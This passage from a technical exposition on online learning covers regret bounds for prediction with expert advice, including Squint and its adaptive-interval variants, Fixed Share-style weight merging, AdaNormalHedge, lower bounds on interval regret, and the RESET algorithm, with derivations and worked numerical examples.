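Squint's guarantee covers any group $\mathcal G$ of good experts, which the forecaster doesn't need to know. Let $\pi(\mathcal G)$ be the group's total prior weight, and let $R_{\mathcal G}$ and $V_{\mathcal G}$ be the averages of $R_k$ and $V_k$ over the group, weighted by the prior. Then $R_{\mathcal G}$ is at most of order

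$$\sqrt{V_{\mathcal G}\,\big(\ln\ln T-\ln\pi(\mathcal G)\big)}+\ln\ln T-\ln\pi(\mathcal G).$$

If 100 of 1,000 experts are good and all have equal prior weight, $-\ln\pi(\mathcal G)$ is 2.3, compared with 6.9 for a single expert. But the bound compares the forecaster with the group's average, not its best member.

The $\ln\ln T$ arises because the right learning rate is unknown. To keep it small, the prior should give about the same weight to every range from $\eta/2$ to $\eta$, which requires a density proportional to $1/\eta$. The integral of that density diverges near zero, so it is not a proper prior. Koolen and van Erven can still use it because the factor $\eta$ in Squint's weights cancels it. The sum over learning rates then becomes the integral of $e^{\eta R_k-\eta^2V_k}$ from 0 to ½, which has a closed form. With it, Squint needs only on the order of $K$ operations per round, like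 Hedge.

### The proof through a surrogate loss

The proof is easiest with a finite grid of learning rates. For $T=10{,}000$, the grid $\Gamma$ contains the seven rates ½, ¼ and so on down to 1/128, each with prior weight 1/7. Neuteboom, following a 2018 paper by van der Hoeven, van Erven and Kotłowski, treats every pair of a learning rate and an expert as an expert in a second game, with the surrogate loss

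$$f_t(\eta,k)=-\eta\,r_{t,k}+\eta^2r_{t,k}^2.$$

Over all rounds, this loss adds up to $-\eta R_k+\eta^2V_k$. In the second game the forecaster uses Hedge with learning rate 1, which gives each pair a weight $P_t(\eta,k)$ proportional to $\gamma(\eta)\pi(k)e^{\eta R_k-\eta^2V_k}$, where $R_k$ and $V_k$ are the totals up to round $t-1$. Squint's weight on expert $k$ is proportional to the sum of $\eta P_t(\eta,k)$ over the learning rates.

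Let $m_t$ be the mix loss in the second game. It is never negative. To see this, apply the inequality $e^{x-x^2}\le1+x$, valid for $x\ge-\frac12$, to $x=\eta r_{t,k}$:

$$e^{-m_t}=\sum_{\eta,k}P_t(\eta,k)\,e^{\eta r_{t,k}-\eta^2r_{t,k}^2}\;\le\;1+\sum_{\eta,k}P_t(\eta,k)\,\eta\,(h_t-\ell_{t,k})\;=\;1.$$

The last sum is zero because $h_t$ is the average of the experts' losses with weights proportional to $\eta P_t(\eta,k)$. This holds for any choice of $P_t$.

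The static bound for mix loss says that the forecaster's total exceeds the total of any pair by at most the logarithm of one over that pair's prior weight. Since the forecaster's total is at least zero,

$$0\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^Tm_t\;\le\;-\eta R_k+\eta^2V_k+\ln\frac{1}{\gamma(\eta)\pi(k)},$$

and rearranging gives a bound on the real regret:

$$R_k\;\le\;\eta V_k+\frac1\eta\ln\frac{|\Gamma|}{\pi(k)}\qquad\text{for every }\eta\in\Gamma.$$

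For a group of experts $\mathcal G$, the logarithm becomes $A=\ln|\Gamma|-\ln\pi(\mathcal G)$. Neuteboom chooses the best rate in the grid and simplifies to get $R_{\mathcal G}\le2\sqrt{2V_{\mathcal G}A}+4A$, with $A$ replaced by 1 if it is less than 1.

For 16 experts, 10,000 rounds and one good expert, $A$ is 4.7. If $V=100$, Squint's simplified bound is 80, but the bound computed directly from the best rate in the grid is 44. In the worst case, $V=10{,}000$, the direct bound is 458, about four times Hedge's 118. The direct bound is smaller than Hedge's only if $V$ is below about 675, or 7% of the number of rounds.

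The inequality in the proof requires $\eta r_{t,k}\ge-\frac12$, so the learning rates stop at ½ and the losses must lie in a range of length 1. *Lipschitz Adaptivity with Multiple Learning Rates in Online Learning* (2019) points out that Squint can fail on wider ranges and extends it to ranges that are unknown in advance. Luo (2026), in *A Short Note on a Variant of the Squint Algorithm*, uses the same inequality for a version in which all experts share one variance. Luo's bound has the same form as Squint's, with the shared variance in place of $V_k$, and either bound can be the smaller one. Luo's bound also resembles one that *A second order regret bound for NormalHedge* (2026) proves for a forecaster with no learning rate.

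### Why CBCE hides the improvement

The obvious way to adapt Squint to changing environments, which Neuteboom analyses, is to let CBCE choose among copies of it on the covering intervals. The copies' base regret depends on the variance, but CBCE's meta-regret bound, of order $\sqrt{|I|\ln b}$, grows with the interval's length and stays large even if the variance is zero. For 1,000 rounds ending at round 10,000, the meta-regret bound is about 1,800 with Neuteboom's constant and 900 with the exact constant.

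Each copy of Squint computes the difference between its own loss and the expert's, so its bound on the base regret involves the copy's variance, not the forecaster's. These variances can differ if the forecaster follows another copy.

Jun and colleagues' second gambler has a bound that depends on the total difference between the forecaster's and the copy's losses, so it would reduce the meta-regret on easy data. But that difference is not Squint's variance, and it can be large when a new copy still spreads its weight over all the experts and the forecaster has already found the best one.

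### Squint-CE

Neuteboom's solution is to place the meta-algorithm in the second game, where the loss is mix loss and the price of choosing among copies is only a logarithm. Each covering interval has a copy that maintains its own distribution $P_t^J(\eta,k)$ over pairs, starting from the prior. In each round, Squint-CE does the following:

1. The meta-algorithm averages the distributions of the running copies into a single distribution $P_t$ over pairs.
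2. The forecaster computes its weights on the experts from $P_t$, exactly as Squint does.
3. Every running copy updates its distribution with the surrogate loss $f_t$, which uses the forecaster's regrets $r_{t,k}$ and not the copy's.
4. The meta-algorithm updates the weights of the running copies by Hedge with learning rate 1, charging each copy its mix loss.

Copies that are not running count as sleeping experts. Step 2 removes the learning rate after the averaging, whereas in CBCE with Squint each copy removes it first and then passes on weights over experts alone.

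The proof follows the static one. The mix loss $m_t$ of the combined distribution is non-negative, since that step holds for any $P_t$. To bound its sum from above, Neuteboom splits the interval into covering pieces. On each piece, the meta-algorithm's mix loss exceeds that of the piece's copy by at most the logarithm of the number of copies, which is at most $\ln(2T)$ for a game of $T$ rounds. The copy's mix loss exceeds the average surrogate loss of the good group by at most $\ln|\Gamma|-\ln\pi(\mathcal G)$. An interval has at most $2\log_2(|I|+2)$ pieces, so the total cost is

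$$A_I=2\log_2(|I|+2)\,\big(\ln(2T)+\ln|\Gamma|-\ln\pi(\mathcal G)\big).$$

Choosing the learning rate as before, and counting the regret and the variance only over the interval, gives the theorem

$$R_{I,\mathcal G}\;\le\;2\sqrt{2V_{I,\mathcal G}\,A_I}+4A_I.$$

The meta-algorithm's overhead now multiplies the variance instead of the interval's length, so the bound has no separate term of order $\sqrt{|I|\ln b}$ and can stay small on a long interval if the variance is small.

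The theorem's constants can make its bound vacuous. With 16 experts, one of them good, and an interval of 1,000 rounds ending at round $T=10{,}000$ with $V=100$, $A_I$ is 292 and the theorem's bound is 1,649, although the regret can't exceed 1,000. The bound before the simplification, $\eta V+A_I/\eta$ with the best rate in the grid, is 633. This is below 1,000 but still far above 44, the static bound for a copy of Squint started at the beginning of the interval.

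Neuteboom then tries to reduce the $\ln(2T)$ term by replacing the equal prior weights on the copies with CBCE's prior, which favours copies that start early. The term becomes $\frac12+3\ln b$, which no longer grows with the length of the game. But its constant factor is larger, and for $T=10{,}000$ the new term is lower only on intervals that end by round 22. In the example, $A_I$ rises to 655.

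With equal weights, the algorithm needs no such repair. Copies that haven't started yet don't affect the forecaster, so only copies that started by round $b$ count in the proof. There are fewer than $2b$ of them, so the term is $\ln(2b)$.

The factor $2\log_2(|I|+2)$ is the main problem. It appears because the proof switches to a new copy on every piece, and each switch contributes the full $\ln(2T)+\ln|\Gamma|-\ln\pi(\mathcal G)$. The three terms account for finding the new copy among all the copies, finding the learning rate again, and finding the good experts again.

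Counting more carefully helps only a little. The interval from 9,001 to 10,000 needs ten pieces, fewer than the maximum, which lowers $A_I$ to 146. Orabona applies the sleeping-expert guarantee once to all the pieces of a cover together instead of once to each piece. In Squint-CE, the same idea reduces the meta-algorithm's contribution to the bound for $m$ pieces from $m\ln(2T)$ to $m\ln(2T/m)$, which still has $m$ as a factor. This lowers 292 to 232.

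### Paying only once

For mix loss, Fixed Share needs no covering intervals because it merges the weights of virtual experts that start at different times. Squint's second game also uses mix loss, so the same merging should work there.

Koolen and van Erven come close to this at the end of their discussion of combinatorial games. They suggest running Fixed Share on mix loss at about $\log_2T$ learning rates and combining the runs to get variance bounds for a changing best expert. As sketched, this lets experts regain weight after a change, but not learning rates, so a learning rate that suits the current interval may have almost no weight left if it did badly earlier.

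Other papers contain parts of the construction. *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* (2026) uses a second-moment term to bound the loss of Fixed Share relative to a fixed expert on every interval, but sets the learning rate from a scale chosen in advance. *Adaptive and Efficient Algorithms for Tracking the Best Expert* (2019) proves a bound over the whole game that depends on the squared losses of the best sequence of experts. A short literature search found no worked-out version of the full construction, so the original derivation below includes every step.

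Create a virtual expert for every start time $s$, learning rate $\eta$ and expert $k$, with the surrogate loss $f_t(\eta,k)$ from round $s$ on. This loss doesn't depend on $s$, so the weights merge over start times as in Fixed Share. The forecaster therefore keeps one weight $P_t(\eta,k)$ per pair, starting from $P_1(\eta,k)=\gamma(\eta)\pi(k)$. After each round it performs the Hedge update and then shares:

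$$\hat P_t(\eta,k)=P_t(\eta,k)\,e^{m_t-f_t(\eta,k)},\qquad
P_{t+1}(\eta,k)=\frac{t}{t+1}\,\hat P_t(\eta,k)+\frac{1}{t+1}\,\gamma(\eta)\pi(k).$$

It computes its weights on the experts from $P_t$ as Squint does. The sharing step returns weight to every expert at every learning rate.

Now take any interval $I=[a,b]$ and any pair. By the first equation, $m_t-f_t(\eta,k)$ equals $\ln(\hat P_t/P_t)$. The weight at the start of the interval is at least $\gamma(\eta)\pi(k)/a$, and each sharing step inside the interval leaves at least a fraction $t/(t+1)$ of the weight. The other factors cancel, and since no weight exceeds 1,

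$$\sum_{t=a}^b\big(m_t-f_t(\eta,k)\big)\;\le\;\ln\frac{a}{\gamma(\eta)\pi(k)}+\sum_{t=a}^{b-1}\ln\frac{t+1}{t}\;=\;\ln\frac{b}{\gamma(\eta)\pi(k)}.$$

Every $m_t$ is non-negative, since that part of Squint's proof holds for any distribution. The surrogate losses over the interval add up to $-\eta R_{I,k}+\eta^2V_{I,k}$. Therefore, for every interval and every rate in the grid,

$$R_{I,k}\;\le\;\eta V_{I,k}+\frac{A}{\eta},\qquad A=\ln b+\ln|\Gamma|-\ln\pi(k).$$

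For a group of good experts, we also average the argument over the group with weights $Q(k)=\pi(k)/\pi(\mathcal G)$. The average of $\ln\hat P_b(\eta,k)$ is at most the average of $\ln Q(k)$, because relative entropy is non-negative, and the prior adds the average of $-\ln\pi(k)$. The sum is at most $-\ln\pi(\mathcal G)$, so the bound holds for the group with that term in $A$. The rest of the static proof applies unchanged and gives $2\sqrt{2V_{I,\mathcal G}A}+4A$, again with $A$ at least 1.

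The result has no factor $\ln|I|$ because the proof compares the forecaster with one virtual expert that is active for the whole interval, so the penalties for the start time, the learning rate and the expert each enter the bound only once. The next table gives the bounds for the earlier example, with 16 experts, one of them good, $V=100$ and the interval from 9,001 to 10,000.

| Forecaster | $A$ | Bound with the best rate in the grid | Simplified bound |
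|---|---|---|---|
| Squint restarted in round 9,001 | 4.7 | 44 | 80 |
| Merged weights | 13.9 | 78 | 161 |
| Squint-CE, counting the ten pieces exactly | 146 | 342 | 927 |
| Squint-CE, as stated | 292 | 633 | 1,649 |
| Squint-CE with CBCE's prior | 655 | 1,360 | 3,343 |

Merging also reduces computation. The forecaster keeps $7\times16=112$ weights in every round, whereas in round 10,000 Squint-CE runs 14 copies with 112 weights each, or 1,568 in total.

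The bound remains useful on hard data. If $V$ equals the full 1,000 rounds, the bound is 236, while the bound for CBCE with Hedge is 1,027 even with the exact covering constant. It is informative for every interval of more than 56 rounds that ends by round 10,000, since the rate $\eta=\frac12$ already gives $|I|/2+2A$. In the worst case it is of order $\sqrt{|I|(\ln b+\ln K+\ln\ln T)}$, so the forecaster is strongly adaptive.

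In the example of experts A and B, who change places after 500 of 1,000 rounds, the grid has five rates and $A=\ln(1000\cdot5\cdot2)=9.2$. Expert B has no loss in the second half, so $r_{t,B}$ lies between 0 and 1 and $V$ is at most $R$. With $\eta=\frac12$ the bound becomes $R\le R/2+2A$, so the regret is at most $4A$, about 37. Hedge's regret over the same rounds is 491. The bound of 37 would be the same if B's good period began earlier and ended in the same round, because it depends only on the last round $b$.

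Random losses give a similar result. Suppose that on some interval the losses are independent from round to round and one expert's mean loss is at least $\Delta$ lower than every other's. Each unit of weight on the other experts adds at least $\Delta$ to the expected regret in a round and at most 1 to the variance, so the expected variance is at most the expected regret divided by $\Delta$. Substituting this into the bound and choosing a rate near $\Delta/2$ limits the expected regret to order $A/\Delta$. With 16 experts and $\Delta=0.2$, the expected regret is at most 297 on any such interval that ends by round 10,000, regardless of the interval's length.

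The forecaster can favour early intervals by changing the sharing rate, as in Fixed Share. If the forecaster shares a fraction $1/t^2$ before round $t$, the term $\ln b$ becomes $\ln(a(a+1))$, or at most $\ln2$ when the interval starts in round 1. Over the whole game, $A$ is then 5.4, close to Squint's 4.7, but for the interval from 9,001 to 10,000 it rises from 13.9 to 22.9.

The grid must extend to about $1/\sqrt T$, so the forecaster still needs an upper limit on the length of the game. The limit can be generous, since preparing for $10^{12}$ rounds requires 20 rates instead of seven and adds about 1 to $A$. The forecaster has to share weight according to the prior, so it cannot use the improper prior $1/\eta$ that gives Squint its closed form, because that prior's total is infinite.

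### AdaNormalHedge

AdaNormalHedge reached interval bounds that adapt to easy data five years before Squint-CE, without covering and without a grid. *Achieving All with No Parameters* builds it on the function

$$\Phi(R,C)=\exp\!\Big(\frac{\max(R,0)^2}{3C}\Big),$$

where $C_k=\sum_t|r_{t,k}|$ adds up the absolute differences between the forecaster's losses and the expert's. The weight of expert $k$ is proportional to its prior weight times $\Phi(R_k+1,C_k+1)-\Phi(R_k-1,C_k+1)$. With one sleeping expert per pair of start time and expert, and initial weights proportional to $1/s^2$, the regret on $[a,b]$ to expert $k$ is of order

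$$\sqrt{C_{I,k}\,\ln(Ka)},$$

if we ignore $\ln\ln$ terms. No term in the length of the interval appears apart from $C_{I,k}$. *Low-Regret Active learning* (2021) uses the same pairs to obtain regret bounds on every interval when the experts are data points that an algorithm might select for labelling.

Because $|r|\le1$, $C$ is at least $V$, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality it is at most $\sqrt{|I|V}$. A bound in $V$ is therefore at least as good in order of growth, but AdaNormalHedge has smaller constants. With equal initial weights in place of $1/s^2$, its theorem gives the following bounds for 16 experts and 1,000 rounds ending at round 10,000.

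| Differences on the interval | $V$ | $C$ | Merged weights | AdaNormalHedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 rounds, otherwise 0 | 100 | 100 | 78 | 69 |
| 0.1 in every round | 10 | 100 | 33 | 69 |
| 0.316 in every round | 100 | 316 | 78 | 122 |
| 1 in every round | 1,000 | 1,000 | 236 | 218 |

Squint's variance term helps most when the forecaster's loss differs slightly from the good expert's in many rounds. When the differences are all 0 or 1, the sums in the two bounds are equal, and AdaNormalHedge has the slightly better bound.

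*Achieving All with No Parameters* shows that a bound in terms of $C$ is enough to get the main benefits of easy data. If expert $k$ has total loss $L$ on the interval, then $C$ is at most $R+2L$, because in each round the expert's loss exceeds the forecaster's by at most the expert's own loss. The regret is then of order $\sqrt{L\ln(Ka)}+\ln(Ka)$. On random losses with a gap $\Delta$, it is of order $\ln(Ka)/\Delta$, as with the merged weights.

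The larger difference is in computation. AdaNormalHedge's virtual experts don't merge, so in round 10,000 it tracks 160,000 of them, each with two totals, while the merged version of Squint has 112 weights. The data-streaming schedule reduces the work per round to order $K\ln t$, but it requires covering intervals again, which raises the regret bound by a factor of order $\sqrt{\ln|I|}$.

Some guarantees that improve on easy data can't hold on every interval. *Impossible Tuning Made Possible* (2021) proves that, with two experts and losses between −1 and 1, no algorithm can keep its regret to each expert $k$ on every interval $I$ within logarithmic factors of $\sqrt{\sum_{t\in I}|\ell_{t,k}|}+1$.

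In the proof, the first expert always has loss 0, so the bound would allow only logarithmic regret to it. The second expert has random losses of −1 and 1 that are slightly better on average. To benefit from this, a forecaster must put weight on the second expert, and if that expert then becomes worse than the first, the forecaster loses too much before it can detect the change. This argument doesn't rule out Squint's bound, because $V$ depends on the difference between an expert's loss and the forecaster's own. For the first expert, $V$ keeps growing while the forecaster relies on the second, even though the first expert's loss is always 0.

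### Curved losses and slow changes

Recent work extends bounds of this kind from a list of experts to a forecaster that chooses a point $x_t$ from a convex set. Zhang and colleagues, in *Dual Adaptivity*, use Squint's surrogate loss with a point $u$ in place of the expert. If $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss at $x_t$, the product $\langle g_t,x_t-u\rangle$ takes the place of $r_{t,k}$, and the variance on an interval is

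$$V_I(u)=\sum_{t\in I}\langle g_t,x_t-u\rangle^2.$$

Their theorem bounds the regret on every interval by a term of order $\sqrt{\ln|I|\,(\ln b+d\ln|I|)\,V_I(u)}$ in $d$ dimensions, plus a term that doesn't depend on the variance. With $K$ experts, $d$ would be $K$, which is much larger than Squint's $\ln K$.

For exp-concave losses, the regret in one round is at most $\langle g_t,x_t-u\rangle-\frac\beta2\langle g_t,x_t-u\rangle^2$, where $\beta$ depends on the curvature. If the inner products sum to at most $c\sqrt V$, where $V$ is the sum of their squares, the total regret is at most $c\sqrt V-\frac\beta2V$. This is at most $c^2/(2\beta)$ for any $V$, so only logarithmic factors remain. The algorithm doesn't use $\beta$, so the type of loss can change during the game, and each interval has the bound that suits its own losses.

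The meta-algorithm comes from *A Second-order Bound with Excess Losses* (2014), which gives each expert its own learning rate and bounds the regret in terms of the squared differences in loss. The bound on the meta-regret to a copy therefore includes the variance between the forecaster and that copy. Zhang and colleagues absorb this variance into the copy's surrogate loss, which avoids the separate $\sqrt{|I|\ln b}$ term that weakens the bound for CBCE with Squint.

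They still need covering, because the merging argument requires a finite list of pairs whose weights the forecaster can store individually, and a continuous set of points can't be listed this way.

Another kind of easy data is a loss function that changes slowly. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning with Gradient-Variation Interval Regret*, measure the change on an interval by the gradient variation $G_I$, the sum over its rounds of the largest squared change in the gradient from one round to the next. They also use $F_I$, the total loss of the best fixed point on the interval. For smooth, non-negative convex losses, their regret on every interval is of order

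$$\min\Big\{\sqrt{\min\{G_I,F_I\}\,\ln F_I\,\ln F_{[1,b]}},\ \sqrt{|I|\ln T}\Big\}.$$

In the experts problem, the gradient is the vector of the experts' losses. If two experts have constant losses of 0.4 and 0.5 for 1,000 rounds, $F_I$ is 400 but $G_I$ is zero. If the best expert has almost no loss while another's loss changes sharply from round to round, $F_I$ is small and $G_I$ is large. A bound over the whole game would add up all the variation, so one stretch of rapidly changing losses would also weaken the guarantee for rounds where the losses are stable.

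Each copy in this method predicts that the next gradient will equal the last one, then corrects itself afterwards. Its regret depends on how wrong these predictions were. Proofs for such methods usually rely on the forecaster's point moving only a little between rounds, but here it can jump whenever a copy starts or stops. Xie and colleagues instead use the smoothness of the losses to cancel the unwanted terms.

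They also start a new copy only when the forecaster's loss since the last start passes a threshold, so few copies start during a stretch with little loss. The number of copies running at once is of order $\ln F_{[1,t]}$, and all of them share one gradient per round.

This schedule removes a logarithm from the worst-case bound, but it makes the remaining logarithms depend on the loss. The bound contains $\ln F_I$ and $\ln F_{[1,b]}$ even when $G_I$ is much smaller than $F_I$. Xie and colleagues leave open whether a single algorithm can replace these with logarithms of the gradient variation.

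## How much of the extra cost is unavoidable?

For 16 experts and an interval of 1,000 rounds ending at round 10,000, the smallest worst-case regret bounds so far are a little over 200, while the bound for Hedge restarted when the interval begins is 37. Some of that difference comes from loose constants, and some comes from not knowing when the interval starts. Lower bounds show how much of it no algorithm can avoid.

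### Mix loss

Under mix loss, an algorithm's worst-case regret on single rounds constrains its regret on longer intervals. Suppose expert $k$ has weight $w$ in some round. If $k$ has loss 0 and all the others have infinite loss, the algorithm's regret in that round is $\ln(1/w)$. Let $\phi(a,b)$ be the algorithm's worst-case regret on the interval $[a,b]$. Every expert must have a weight of at least $e^{-\phi(t,t)}$ in round $t$, however badly it has done so far. At least one of the $K$ experts has a weight of at most $1/K$, so $\phi(t,t)\ge\ln K$.

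The same requirement stops the forecaster from giving a good expert all the weight, because the other $K-1$ experts always hold at least $(K-1)e^{-\phi(t,t)}$ between them. Adamskiy and colleagues turn this into a lower bound. The adversary first plays losses that bring the regret in round $a$ as close as it likes to $\phi(a,a)$. From then on, the best expert of round $a$ has loss 0 and all the others have infinite loss, so the forecaster pays for the weight it has to keep elsewhere:

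$$\phi(a,b)\;\ge\;\phi(a,a)+\sum_{t=a+1}^{b}\ln\frac{1}{1-(K-1)e^{-\phi(t,t)}}.$$

Suppose a forecaster with 16 experts has a worst-case regret of 7 on every single round. It always gives each expert a weight of at least 0.0009, so it loses at least 0.0138 in each round in which it follows a good expert, and its regret on an interval of 1,000 rounds can reach 20.8. If it accepts a regret of 9.6 on single rounds, it can keep less weight on the other experts, and the bound for 1,000 rounds falls to 10.6. This is the lowest possible bound if the single-round regret is the same in every round. Hedge started at the beginning of the interval would have a regret of at most 2.8.

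Fixed Share attains the lower bound. With switching rate $\alpha_t=(K-1)e^{-\phi(t,t)}$, its exact worst-case regret, derived earlier, equals the bound on every interval that starts after round 1 and is no larger than the bound on the others. So for any algorithm, we can convert its single-round regrets into switching rates and obtain a version of Fixed Share whose worst-case regret is no larger on any interval.

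No version of Fixed Share with rates up to $(K-1)/K$ is better than another on all intervals. The regret on round $t$ alone is $\ln((K-1)/\alpha_t)$, so a version that matches another on every one-round interval must have rates at least as high. But higher rates increase the regret on intervals that start in round 1, where the forecaster gains nothing from them. A version can therefore match another on every interval only if it uses the same rates. The possible guarantees form a family of trade-offs, and some version of Fixed Share achieves each one.

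A forecaster has little to gain on late intervals by neglecting early ones, because Fixed Share's worst-case regret on $[a,b]$ depends only on the switching rates in rounds $a$ to $b$. With a rate of $1/t$ and 16 experts, that regret is $\ln15+\ln b$. Suppose another forecaster ignores every interval that starts before round 100 and guarantees regret at least 1 lower than this on all the others. To meet the guarantee on round $t$ alone, it must leave at least $e/t$ of the weight on the fifteen experts that are not currently best. If one expert is perfect from round 100 on, the forecaster's regret grows like $e\ln b$, but the guarantee allows growth of only $\ln b$, so the guarantee fails before round 800. Adamskiy and colleagues prove that a guarantee better by any fixed amount eventually fails, however small the amount and however many early intervals the forecaster ignores.

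They also consider guarantees of the form $g(a)+C$, which depend on the round $a$ where the interval starts but not on when it ends. Such a guarantee is achievable for some constant $C$ exactly when the sum of $e^{-g(t)}$ over all rounds $t$ is finite, so $g(a)=2\ln a$ is achievable and $g(a)=\ln a$ is not. Dropping finitely many terms does not change whether the sum is finite, so a forecaster that gives up its guarantee on intervals that start early can improve only the constant.

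The lower bound has not been extended to other mixable losses, such as square loss, and the problem appears to be still open. The upper bounds carry over to these losses. The lower bound, however, needs an adversary who can give one expert no loss and all the others infinite loss, and under square loss a single outcome determines every expert's loss. Adamskiy and colleagues leave the extension as an open problem, and note that even the static lower bound for mixable losses has a complicated proof. *On the Relation Between Interval Regret and Dynamic Regret* (Wang, Zhao and Zhou, 2026) describes the known interval bounds for exp-concave and strongly convex losses as optimal up to logarithmic factors. The $\ln b$ that adaptivity adds is such a factor, so this description does not settle whether it is necessary.

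### Is the logarithm necessary for losses in [0,1]?

For losses in $[0,1]$, any algorithm has worst-case regret of order at least $\sqrt{|I|\ln K}$ on an interval $I$, even if it only has to do well on that interval. CBCE with Hedge guarantees regret of order $\sqrt{|I|(\ln K+\ln T)}$. The question is whether any algorithm can avoid the $\ln T$. *Strongly Adaptive Online Learning Achieves Uniform Discounted Regret* (Yang, Yang and Zhang, October 2026) still relied on the CBCE bound for general convex losses.

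*Optimal amortized regret in every interval* (Panigrahy and Popat, 2013) states that no algorithm can keep its regret within a constant factor of $\sqrt{|I|}$ on all intervals, even with two experts. The factor must therefore grow with the length of the game. A short literature search found no paper that proves how fast it must grow.

Kapralov and Panigrahy (2010), in *Prediction strategies without loss*, study a forecaster that predicts bits and may abstain. They prove that if its regret to the better of "always 0" and "always 1" is of order $\sqrt{T\ln(1/Z)}$, then on some sequence it does worse than abstaining by an amount of order $Z\sqrt T$. A forecaster that reacts quickly to a trend must therefore lose a little on sequences without one. These losses add up over many short intervals, and the guarantee for the whole game limits their total. The original derivation below makes this precise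 for two experts.

Suppose expert A has loss ½ in every round, and expert B has loss 1 with probability $(1+\varepsilon)/2$ and loss 0 otherwise, independently in each round. Each unit of weight on B then adds $\varepsilon/2$ to the forecaster's expected regret relative to A. If the forecaster guarantees regret of at most $C\sqrt{T\ln T}$ over the whole game, the total weight it gives to B over all rounds is at most $2C\sqrt{T\ln T}/\varepsilon$ in expectation.

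Divide the game into blocks of $n$ rounds. In at least one block, B's expected weight is at most its average over the blocks. By Markov's inequality, the probability that B holds at least half of the total weight in that block is at most

$$p=\frac{4C\sqrt{T\ln T}}{\varepsilon T}.$$

Now reverse B's bias in that block only, so that B is better than A by $\varepsilon/2$ per round. If B still holds less than half of the weight, the forecaster's expected loss is substantially higher than B's. The forecaster can avoid this only by noticing the change, and a standard inequality limits how quickly it can do so. An event with probability $p$ under one distribution can reach probability ½ under another only if the relative entropy between the two distributions is at least $\frac12\ln(1/p)-\ln2$. Reversing the bias for $n$ rounds produces a relative entropy of at most $3n\varepsilon^2$ if $\varepsilon\le\frac12$.

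Take $\varepsilon=\sqrt{\ln T/(30n)}$ and $n=\sqrt T$. The relative entropy is then at most $0.1\ln T$. The probability $p$ is of order $\sqrt{n/T}=T^{-1/4}$, so $\frac12\ln(1/p)$ is $0.125\ln T$ minus a constant. For large $T$, the relative entropy is too small, and with probability at least ½ the forecaster still gives B less than half of the weight. Its expected regret to B in the block is the expected weight on A times $\varepsilon/2$, which is at least

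$$\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\cdot\frac n2\cdot\frac12=\frac{1}{8\sqrt{30}}\sqrt{n\ln T}\approx0.023\sqrt{n\ln T}.$$

Some sequence of losses must produce regret this large. The logarithm is therefore necessary on intervals of length $\sqrt T$, and the same proof, with a smaller constant, covers any length up to $T$ raised to a fixed power below 1. On such intervals, no algorithm with whole-game regret of order $\sqrt{T\ln T}$ can improve on the growth rate of CBCE's bound. The proof gives little information about constants. With a million rounds, $C=1$ and $n=1{,}000$, $p$ exceeds ½ and the derivation gives no bound.

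For longer intervals, of length $n$, the same calculation gives $\ln(T/n)$ in place of $\ln T$, which suggests that the logarithm depends on the range of lengths one forecaster has to handle. A 2022 algorithm by Wan, Tu and Zhang is consistent with this. Given a shortest length $u$ and a longest length $v$, it has regret of order $\sqrt{|I|(1+\ln(v/u))}$ on every interval in that range, for a fixed decision set. With $u=v=n$ the logarithm disappears, but summing the bound over the $T/n$ blocks of a game only guarantees regret of order $T/\sqrt n$ over the whole game.

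### The logarithm disappears from the sum

Suppose we divide the game into segments and add up the forecaster's regret against the best expert on each one. A forecaster that knew the segments could restart Hedge at the start of each and have total regret of order $\sum_I\sqrt{|I|\ln K}$. Adding up CBCE's interval bounds gives a total with an extra $\ln T$ under each square root, which is not the best possible.

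Panigrahy and Popat removed the logarithm for two experts. Their forecaster has total regret below $5\sum_I\sqrt{|I|}$ for every way of dividing the game into segments $I$, and in their numerical estimates for up to 2,000 rounds a constant of about 1 is enough. They use Thomas Cover's result that a forecaster of bits can achieve a given payoff function on every sequence exactly when the function's average over random sequences is at most zero. A long random sequence contains some stretches with unusually many ones, and the excess on the most extreme stretch includes a factor like $\sqrt{\ln T}$. But such stretches are rare, and a division that isolates one of them also contains ordinary segments, whose regret allowances offset the excess on the exceptional one.

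Pasteris, Hicks and colleagues (2024), in *Online Convex Optimisation*, extend the result to any number of experts and to convex losses in general. Their algorithm, RESET, runs one copy of a base algorithm for each length 1, 2, 4 and so on up to $T$, and restarts the copy for length $2^i$ every $2^i$ rounds. It differs from SAOL in how it combines the copies:

1. Start with the advice of the copy for length 1.
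2. Mix this with the advice of the copy for length 2, using Hedge with just two experts.
3. Mix the result with the advice of the copy for length 4, and continue up to length $T$.

The two-expert Hedge at length $2^i$ also restarts every $2^i$ rounds, with a learning rate tuned to that length. In each block, its regret is at most $\sqrt{2\ln2\cdot2^i}$ against both the copy at its own level and the mixture from the levels below.

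For the proof, take any division of the game into segments, and cut each segment into the largest blocks that fit inside it. Consider one such block, of length $2^j$. At its own level, the forecaster pays for the copy's regret and for one mixing step. It also pays for the mixing steps at higher levels, but these are shared with the rest of the longer block that contains it. Pasteris and colleagues charge each short block in proportion to its length, so the share from level $i$ is

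$$\frac{2^j}{2^i}\sqrt{2\ln2\cdot2^i}=\sqrt{2\ln2\cdot2^j}\;\cdot2^{-(i-j)/2}.$$

These shares form a geometric series, and their sum is a constant times $\sqrt{2^j}$ however many levels there are. Adding up the blocks of a segment costs only another constant factor, as with covering intervals. With tuned Hedge as the base algorithm, the total regret is at most

$$\Big(3.42\sqrt{\tfrac12\ln K}+13.8\Big)\sum_I\sqrt{|I|}$$

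for every division into segments at once. For 16 experts, the factor is about 17.8. Near the end of a game of a million rounds, the corresponding factor for CBCE with Hedge is about 38, even with the exact covering constant. In a game of a million rounds divided into segments of 1,000, RESET's bound therefore averages about 563 per segment, whereas CBCE's is above 1,000 on late segments and so gives no information about them.

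The charging argument is also why RESET has no guarantee on individual segments. In a game of 1,024 rounds, the last mixing step can have a regret of up to 37.7. A segment of 16 rounds is assigned 16/1,024 of this, or about 0.6. But the regret need not be spread evenly, and the proof does not rule out the forecaster incurring as much of it as possible within those 16 rounds. The sum stays within its bound because the forecaster then has less regret elsewhere.

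We can see the same limit without looking inside the algorithm. To bound the regret on an interval $I$, divide the game into the part before $I$, the interval itself, and the part after it. The theorem limits the sum of the three regrets to a constant times

$$\sqrt{|\text{before}|}+\sqrt{|I|}+\sqrt{|\text{after}|}.$$

If $I$ is short and lies in the middle of the game, this bound is of order $\sqrt T$, no better than a bound on plain adaptive regret. If the forecaster benefited from changes within the other two parts, its regret there may be negative, and its regret on $I$ can then be even larger. Pasteris and colleagues therefore describe RESET as not necessarily strongly adaptive. By the derivation above, no algorithm could combine a logarithm-free bound on every interval with RESET's guarantee for the whole game.

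### Seeing only one loss

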